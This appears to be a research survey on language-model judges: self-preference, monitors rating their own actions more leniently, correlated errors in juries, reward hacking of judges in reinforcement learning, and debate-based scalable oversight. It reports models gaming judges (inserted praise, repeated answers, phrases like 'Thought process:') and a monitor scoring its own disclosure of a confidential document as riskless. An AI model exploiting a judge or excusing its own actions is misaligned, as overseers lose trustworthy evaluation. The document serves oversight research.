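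Human preferences are a more independent standard of comparison. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected them for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a model from the same family, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, from the same company, by 7. Llama-3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3. One annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the label, so some of the disagreement with the judges may be due to annotator error.

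These results can't be put on one scale, because the studies use different measures (percentage points of votes, a ratio of error rates, and places in a list of eight) and compare the judge with different things (the truth, other models, or people). The task also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too generous to its own failing code in one study and turned down its own everyday answers in another, and both results may be correct. It seems safe to say that many judges have some self-preference beyond what quality and guessing explain, but finding its size, and sometimes its direction, requires testing the particular judge on the particular task.

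### Scoring one's own actions

All these judges saw finished answers in a new conversation. But an agent often checks its own work in the same conversation in which it acted, so the action appears as its own earlier step. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the score. Models rated the same action in a new conversation, in the same reply immediately after producing it, or in the next reply.

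One experiment used patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem. The program's own tests showed whether each patch worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

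When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the figure was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. At 0.89, the model would put about 11 out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch in the wrong order, compared with one at 0.99. Ratings rose mostly for the failing patches, which a check is supposed to catch.

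The large drop appeared when the judge had really written the patch and was rating it in the same conversation. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as though it were the judge's own earlier step, the figure stayed at 0.99, so the layout of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the drop. Telling the judge in a fresh conversation that it had written an unsafe patch, or that another model had, usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

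In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier step. Shifts towards a harsher rating also occurred but were five to ten times rarer. Presenting an action as the model's own step also lowered the risk ratings for 200 computer-use actions that the models had not produced, so the rule from the coding test doesn't always hold.

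Having a judge reason more before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own control, the results were inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to rise in the Qwen models. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code and saw no consistent effect.

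A fresh conversation is an easy fix, and it worked almost perfectly in the coding test. That accuracy is surprising because the model judged the patches without running them, so the failures may have been unusually easy to recognise. The experiments were also short, whereas a working agent may take hundreds of steps. A judge in a fresh conversation also lacks the agent's understanding of the situation, which was the advantage gallabytes saw in having the model inside the agent do the scoring.

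Developers can easily miss the problem if they test a monitor on stored actions. Most of those actions come from other models or from people, so the monitor may do as well in the test as it did on the other model's patches, and then do worse on its own actions.

### Is a separate judge independent?

A fresh copy of the agent doesn't see the action as its own, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge. A model from another company has different gaps, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies still share many mistakes. Shared mistakes matter especially for juries, in which several judges decide by majority vote.

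Take three judges that each give the wrong verdict on 20% of cases:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 80% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 0% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 20% |

If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a jury of three makes about half as many mistakes as one judge. If their errors are identical, the second and third judges add expense but no accuracy, and their agreement creates false confidence. When three independent judges agree, they are wrong only 1.5% of the time (0.8 out of every 52 unanimous verdicts), while three identical judges always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time.

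Real juries fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula gives k when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As more judges join with the same correlation, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth fewer than 2.5 independent votes.

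Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. On the MNLI dataset, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label that 100 people chose most often counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

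| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy, even when they used the correct labels. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong.

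The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the jury, because nobody can identify the best judge without ground truth. The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so picking a judge at random would, on average, do 4.5 points worse than the jury. The items may also exaggerate how often models share mistakes. Kohli chose the collection partly for how much people disagree about its items, and the models used the label "contradiction" too often. If they all apply it more broadly than most people do, they will get the same items wrong. Their errors could be less correlated on questions with a clear answer.

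A jury can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, used a jury of 21 combinations of models and prompts that was worth only about 2.6 votes but still beat each of its members. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same family and 0.34 if they came from different families, so adding another company's model helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the jury.

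Models from different companies can still be wrong on the same comparisons. In the human-preference data of Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge, and judges from the same family agreed barely more than unrelated ones. In more than half of their unanimous errors, the human annotator had called a tie, so some of the shared error comes from the judges' tendency to avoid calling ties.

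The benefit of a jury is quite predictable once the correlation between errors has been measured. Yang and colleagues tested this on repeated votes from one model. Predictions of the jury's accuracy that used the measured correlation were typically off by less than one point, compared with 8 to 9 points for predictions that assumed independent errors.

A jury of models can reduce self-preference, because a model that favours its own answer has only one vote among several, but it can't correct a mistake that most of its members share. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families on the instructions about text, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some self-preference remained, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of their families.

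Checking for shared mistakes requires ground truth, because agreement looks the same whether the judges are all right or all wrong. The sample also has to contain enough errors. If three judges each err on 20% of cases, 100 labelled cases contain about 20 errors per judge. Any two of them would both be wrong on about 4 cases if their errors were independent, and on all 20 if their errors were identical, so even a small sample can distinguish these extremes. For judges that err on 2% of cases, the same test needs about 1,000 labelled cases.

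## Training experiments in which a model learns from a judge's scores

Unlike the tests described so far, reinforcement learning changes the model being judged, by making the outputs that the judge rewards more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of a model's answers before training. Those answers earn as much reward as correct ones, so the model learns to produce more of them. The judge then makes more mistakes, even though it hasn't changed.

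### How training finds a judge's mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores mostly cancel out over many answers, but bias is consistent, so a model can learn to exploit it. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the scores by exploiting this bias instead of improving the answers.

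*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) mentions judges that accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. But training can reinforce such a trick only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. A trick that always fools the judge but that the model never tries is therefore less dangerous than one that works half the time and already appears in 2% of the model's answers. At that rate, if the model answers each question eight times, about 15% of questions will have at least one answer with the trick.

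Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If seven of eight answers earn a reward of 1, each of the seven has an advantage of 0.4, but if just one does, its advantage is 2.6. When a question is too hard for the model, the one rewarded answer is often one that fooled the judge, and training reinforces it strongly because its advantage is so high.

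A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that the two may not match. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a reward on the answers the model gives during training.

### Overoptimisation and early self-rewarding models

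In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, who would have been too expensive, and trained other reward models to imitate it using its labels. They then optimised language models against these imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the imitation's score kept rising, an effect they called overoptimisation.

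Later work found the same curve elsewhere. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from where they started, then:

true reward = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at some distance and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, where the model is no better than before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that it is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

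*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a model supplying its own reward. According to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), early methods of this kind often prompted the model to act as a judge. This took a lot of computation, so developers typically collected the verdicts first and trained on them in rounds. Newer methods calculate a reward directly from the model's answers during training, most commonly by majority vote.

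### Training on a majority vote

The model answers a question many times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, but it assumes that an answer the model gives often is more likely to be right.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this training drives the probability of the model's most frequent answer towards 100%, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one complete update would move it:

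new share = m × share / (m × share + 1 − share)

Here m is a number above 1 that depends on how tightly training ties the model to its previous version. Real updates go only part of the way. With m = 2, a question on which one answer leads by 40% to 35% develops like this:

| Updates | Leading answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
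| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 6 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 98% if the leading answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 1% if the second answer is correct. The reward rises from 40% to 98% either way, so it doesn't indicate whether accuracy is rising or falling.

The table assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With only a few samples, a narrow lead often fails to show, and the question moves slowly at first. For a question with two possible answers and three samples per vote, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push towards the correct answer, whose current share is p:

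push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive above 50% (0.084 at 70%) and negative below it (only −0.005 at 49%). *Co-RL* (2026) proves that 50% is also an unstable tipping point for larger odd numbers of samples.

This difference in speed can make accuracy rise early in training and fall later. Suppose a model starts out giving the correct answer 70% of the time on half the questions and 49% of the time on the other half. Accuracy on the first half improves quickly while accuracy on the second barely changes, so overall accuracy rises from about 60% to 67%. Then accuracy on the second half falls towards zero, and overall accuracy drops to 50%.

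He et al. saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked at least as well as training on the correct answers, as measured on three sets of competition problems. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence and tuned the settings of all five methods, but nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to around 1,000 training steps.

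The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its confidence instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

The early gains are useful if developers stop training in time. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.4% on a set of mathematics problems before training, and 78.2% after training on either majority votes or correct answers. Their method rewards answers that the model's intermediate steps already point towards. Training with it raised the score to 78.4%, and its rewards stayed accurate for longer than those from voting.

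### Why the number of questions matters

The calculation for separate questions doesn't explain the worst collapses, in which a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. It also doesn't explain why He and colleagues found training stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Accuracy on other problems improved even when the model trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong.

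Ding traces the collapse to what the questions have in common. A model might have a slight general bias towards answering "0". Every question can strengthen this bias, whereas what the model has learnt about one particular question changes only when that question comes up. With more questions, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared bias has longer to grow. In a simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

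number of questions = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F\*/F))

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly it affects each question, F is the initial push on a question and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. If δ is 0.01 and the favoured answers start at 62%, collapse begins at about 220 questions for λ = 0.2 and about 900 for λ = 0.1. In a small neural network, removing the shared bias prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The formula was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse, because λ and similar quantities change as a network learns.

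### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can also give a verdict on each answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After each solution, they showed the model the problem and the solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes", so 0.9 gave a reward of −0.11 and 0.5 gave −0.69. The current version of the model scored its own solutions, so the evaluator changed with every update. A comparison run used the same training method but based the reward on the correct answers.

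Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required format, because an answer counted only if a program could find it inside a box. Even so, the model that scored itself without access to the answers learnt about as fast throughout training as the one that had them.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the self-scored training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the reward kept rising because the model had learnt to write text that made it answer "Yes" when scoring its own solutions. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. The model repeated the final answer many times or wrote that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

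Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own score with those of three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that raised its scores from most of the evaluators. Juries have the same weakness when their members share mistakes, and here training rewarded the model for exploiting those mistakes.

In another run, the evaluator saw the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, accuracy declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also have helped, because it means an empty phrase gains little on most prompts but can lose a lot on the few where the evaluator knows the answer. Raising the probability of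 "Yes" from 0.8 to 0.99 adds only 0.2 to the reward, while a probability of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9.

The method can also reward qualities that an answer key can't measure. In one experiment, each training problem came with the correct answer, but each test problem came with a random one. Models trained with the answer key, or with an evaluator that was asked "Is the answer correct?", tended to justify whatever answer they were given. A model trained with an evaluator that was asked whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer scored over 80% on the same test.

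All these results come from one small model and mostly from easy mathematics. A model that can solve nearly every problem is also likely to be good at checking its own solutions, so 1% may not be enough for harder tasks.

### Separate judges that don't change

A frozen judge at least can't drift along with the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against frozen judges that saw no reference answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the model. These are some of the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

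| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Answers the judge accepts before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. When Wang trained on the correct answers instead of the judges' scores, the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model made no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve with the judges' scores is not evidence against the judges, although its drops in accuracy are.

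Even the strongest judge accepted some fluent but wrong answers. In one problem, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

These results look much worse than Rentschler and Roberts's, but the starting points differ. Wang's models had already learnt from 2,000 worked solutions before training on the judge's scores, so they had less to gain from learning how to set out an answer. In both experiments, training eventually raised the judge's approval without raising accuracy.

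Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be harder to fool. Wang also asked whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model, but 12 combinations were too few to tell. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about weaker judges.

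### Praise in place of quality

The same thing happens in larger projects. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates computer environments for training agents, for example by predicting what a terminal would print after a given command. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. During training, the model began to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate.

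The team responded in three ways. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and marked it right or wrong, and the team combined the judge's scores with these checks in a ratio of nine to one. The judge's instructions also required an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so the model could not raise its score in those cases by praising its own work. Finally, the judge saw only the prediction, not the model's reasoning, where the model might also have praised its work.

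Training was then stable. The program's checks probably weren't enough on their own. If the judge's score and the program's check are weighted nine to one, praise that raises the judge's total from 15 to 20 out of 25 adds 4.5 points, while failing the program's check subtracts only 2.5.

Many open-ended tasks have no part that a program can check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested models trained on medical and science rubrics and found that they learnt to satisfy the training judge, while a stronger judge found their answers no better. It proposes leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on exploiting any one of them. This makes reward hacking harder but adds no information about which answers are good.

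### Training the verifier as well

The best evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work comes from mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system that writes proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't check step by step. They collected 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a fatal error. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematician's score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

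This reward had a loophole because a verifier could correctly score a bad proof 0 while citing a flaw that didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's explanations, and the team trained a second checker on these scores to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the verifier's score. Adding the checker's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. The second checker also measured this quality, so some of the rise may reflect explanations that the checker scores highly but that are no better.

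The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof writer. When the writer had to produce and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The team changed this by paying for accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − difference between own score and proof score) × quality of the assessment

If the assessment is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

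| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model writing the proof gets no reward if it claims that a failed proof is correct, and a small reward if it admits the failure. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes. When it got several attempts, its proofs improved from one to the next.

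As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the second checker to confirm any flaws it reported. If enough examinations agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If none found a real flaw, the proof received 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts.

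The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

The system received a lot of outside information: the marking criteria, two sets of expert scores and the later spot checks. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Experts agree less about research plans, and a plan can fail for reasons that aren't written in it.

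He and colleagues tried self-verification on a number puzzle, without any expert scores. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 7 and 25 to make 68 (25 × 3 − 7). Finding the expression can be hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. About 200 steps into training, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it found ways to exploit them. They then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. A base model learnt well with only one of two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions worked with both and improved from over 60% to over 80%. The outside help here came from the task, which has a simple test that the model could already carry out fairly well.

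### When the standard moves with the model

A fixed standard doesn't prevent reward hacking. Wang's judges never changed, and models still learned to exploit them. Accuracy also fell with two of the frozen evaluators that Rentschler and Roberts tested, and early in training a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as one that changed.

A fixed judge makes scores from different stages of training comparable. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 under a fixed judge, either the answers have improved or the model has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When the model scores its own answers, it may also have become more lenient. Developers can test for this by saving some early answers and having the current model score them again. If answers that used to average 0.6 now average 0.8, much of the apparent progress comes from the change in the judge.

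DeepSeek's verifier changed between rounds too, but it had learnt from experts' scores, and people checked samples of its later labels. A model that learns only from its own majority vote gets no such correction. In the example where a wrong answer leads by 40% to 35%, the correct answer appears in only 1% of the samples after six updates. The correct answer could still have won an early vote, but by then it will almost never win a new one.

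## Experiments in which a weaker judge gets help

Experts' scores helped keep DeepSeek's verifier accurate, but experts have time to score only a few outputs, and some are too hard even for them to score. Researchers have therefore tried having stronger models help a weaker judge. The judge reads arguments about an answer and decides whether they are sound, which may be easier than assessing the answer unaided. Methods for supervising a model with a less capable judge are called scalable oversight.

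### One faulty program, judged in three ways

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list. For 4, −6, 5, 2, the answer is 7, the sum of the last two numbers. The model's program adds up the numbers from left to right, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and returns the highest total. On this list the totals are 4, 0, 5 and 7, so the program returns the correct answer, 7. But it fails if every number is negative. For −5, −2, it returns 0 instead of −2.

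In direct judging, the judge sees only the task and the program. A weak judge might try the first list, get 7, and accept the program.

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge may be able to question it. The consultant could go through the first list step by step and explain why the program resets its total. The explanation would be true, but the judge would accept the faulty program with more confidence than before.

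In debate, two models argue against each other. When one defends the program, the other can point out what happens with the list −5, −2. The judge might never have thought of that list, but it only has to work through two numbers to see that the program gives the wrong answer.

An opponent can also make false claims, such as that a correct program fails on the list 3, −1, 2. The judge will dismiss this objection if it tries the list, but will reject the program if it takes the opponent's word.

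### Debate in 2024

The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps weaker judges in practice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about two-option questions from nine datasets, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

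In three of the datasets, only the debaters could read the article the question was about. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotes were real. All but the weakest judge did better with debate than with neither debate nor the article, and better still when they could read the article themselves.

On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Much of debate's benefit on the other datasets probably came from giving the judge facts it lacked.

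Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would be right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it picks as correct. As the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article, so a judge that always accepted its answer would also be right 84% of the time, but would miss all of the consultant's mistakes.

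Kenton and colleagues found that an open consultant, which chooses the answer it argues for, convinced judges about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Losing those right answers is probably worthwhile in training, where accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

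### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge then ruled on whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

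The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which program tests can check, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solution has to match a hidden grid exactly. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
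| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gains are in macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". For each verdict:

F1 = 2 × times the judge rightly gave it / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict)

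If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 60% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. Macro-F1 therefore usefully penalises a judge that always agrees with the proposer. However, a judge that tosses a coin would score about 0.495, so a gain in macro-F1 could come partly from the judge merely saying "incorrect" more often.

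The rates of each type of error are better evidence that debate helped. In the three successful pairings, wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. A judge that had only become stricter would have rejected more correct solutions too. The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt, though. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy.

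Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

Debate can fail even when checking is easier than producing. All five of the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at solving the problems. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at checking than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution, so the critic had little to add.

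The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict to see whether it had checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Both judges tended to summarise what the critic had said.

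Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. It is also unclear how much the successful judges' checking contributed. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, which would also have happened if they had copied its verdicts. Copying works well when the critic is honest, and these critics were free to take whichever side they believed. Checking would matter most with a critic that was trying to mislead the judge, and the experiment didn't include one.

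Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the scores. Developers could therefore score answers with a much shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict. Longer debates might still help in training, but the study didn't test this.

One list of numbers can easily demonstrate a program's flaw. An objection to a research plan, such as a critic's claim that a study needs more participants, may be harder to settle. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break such plans into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they haven't tested this.

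### Consultants who try to agree

In an ordinary debate, a model has to keep defending its answer even after a good argument against it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models switch answers. Two models, acting as consultants, looked for the claim central to their disagreement, examined it, and then kept their own answer or adopted the other's. They had up to five rounds to agree before a weaker judge gave its verdict.

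The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. These are the average results for two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both consultants argue independently | 57.0% |
| Consultants try to agree | 62.1% |
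| Stronger consultant's original answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the consultants' two answers. Letting them try to agree was much better, but slightly worse than taking the stronger consultant's answer from the beginning. (Someone would have to know which consultant was stronger, which in practice requires some questions with known answers.)

The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. It therefore offered almost no protection when both consultants settled on the wrong answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, accuracy after the discussion was about 38%, although Claude's original answers had been right 64% of the time.

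This also helps explain why the weakest judges gained most. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judge, but was about 3 points worse for the two stronger ones. A weak judge benefits when the consultants settle a question it couldn't have settled itself, while a stronger judge can learn from their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants are honest, but two dishonest consultants could easily fool a judge that accepts nearly every consensus.

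### When the gap gets wider

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable. Models played four games in which an overseer tried to thwart an opponent. In one, the opponent hid a flaw in a program that the overseer had to find. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge and its opponents were the debaters.

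Each model received separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, as an overseer and as an opponent:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how these ratings change with a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

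They used the lines to study oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps chosen for each game, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a secret killer), 10.0% in spotting the hidden flaw, and 9.4% in stopping a simulated AI from escaping. It was 51.7% in debate, but a judge that picks a side at random wins 50% of debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

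The chances generally fell further as the gap grew. These projections come from simplified games, not from measurements of a whole chain, and mistakes in one step could make the next harder or easier. In debate, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, but the debaters' ratings stayed about the same as their ability rose, so more capable debaters weren't noticeably harder to judge.

### People as judges

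Replacing a weak model with a person doesn't remove the problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier consultancy experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people see an AI's answer and then try to check it.

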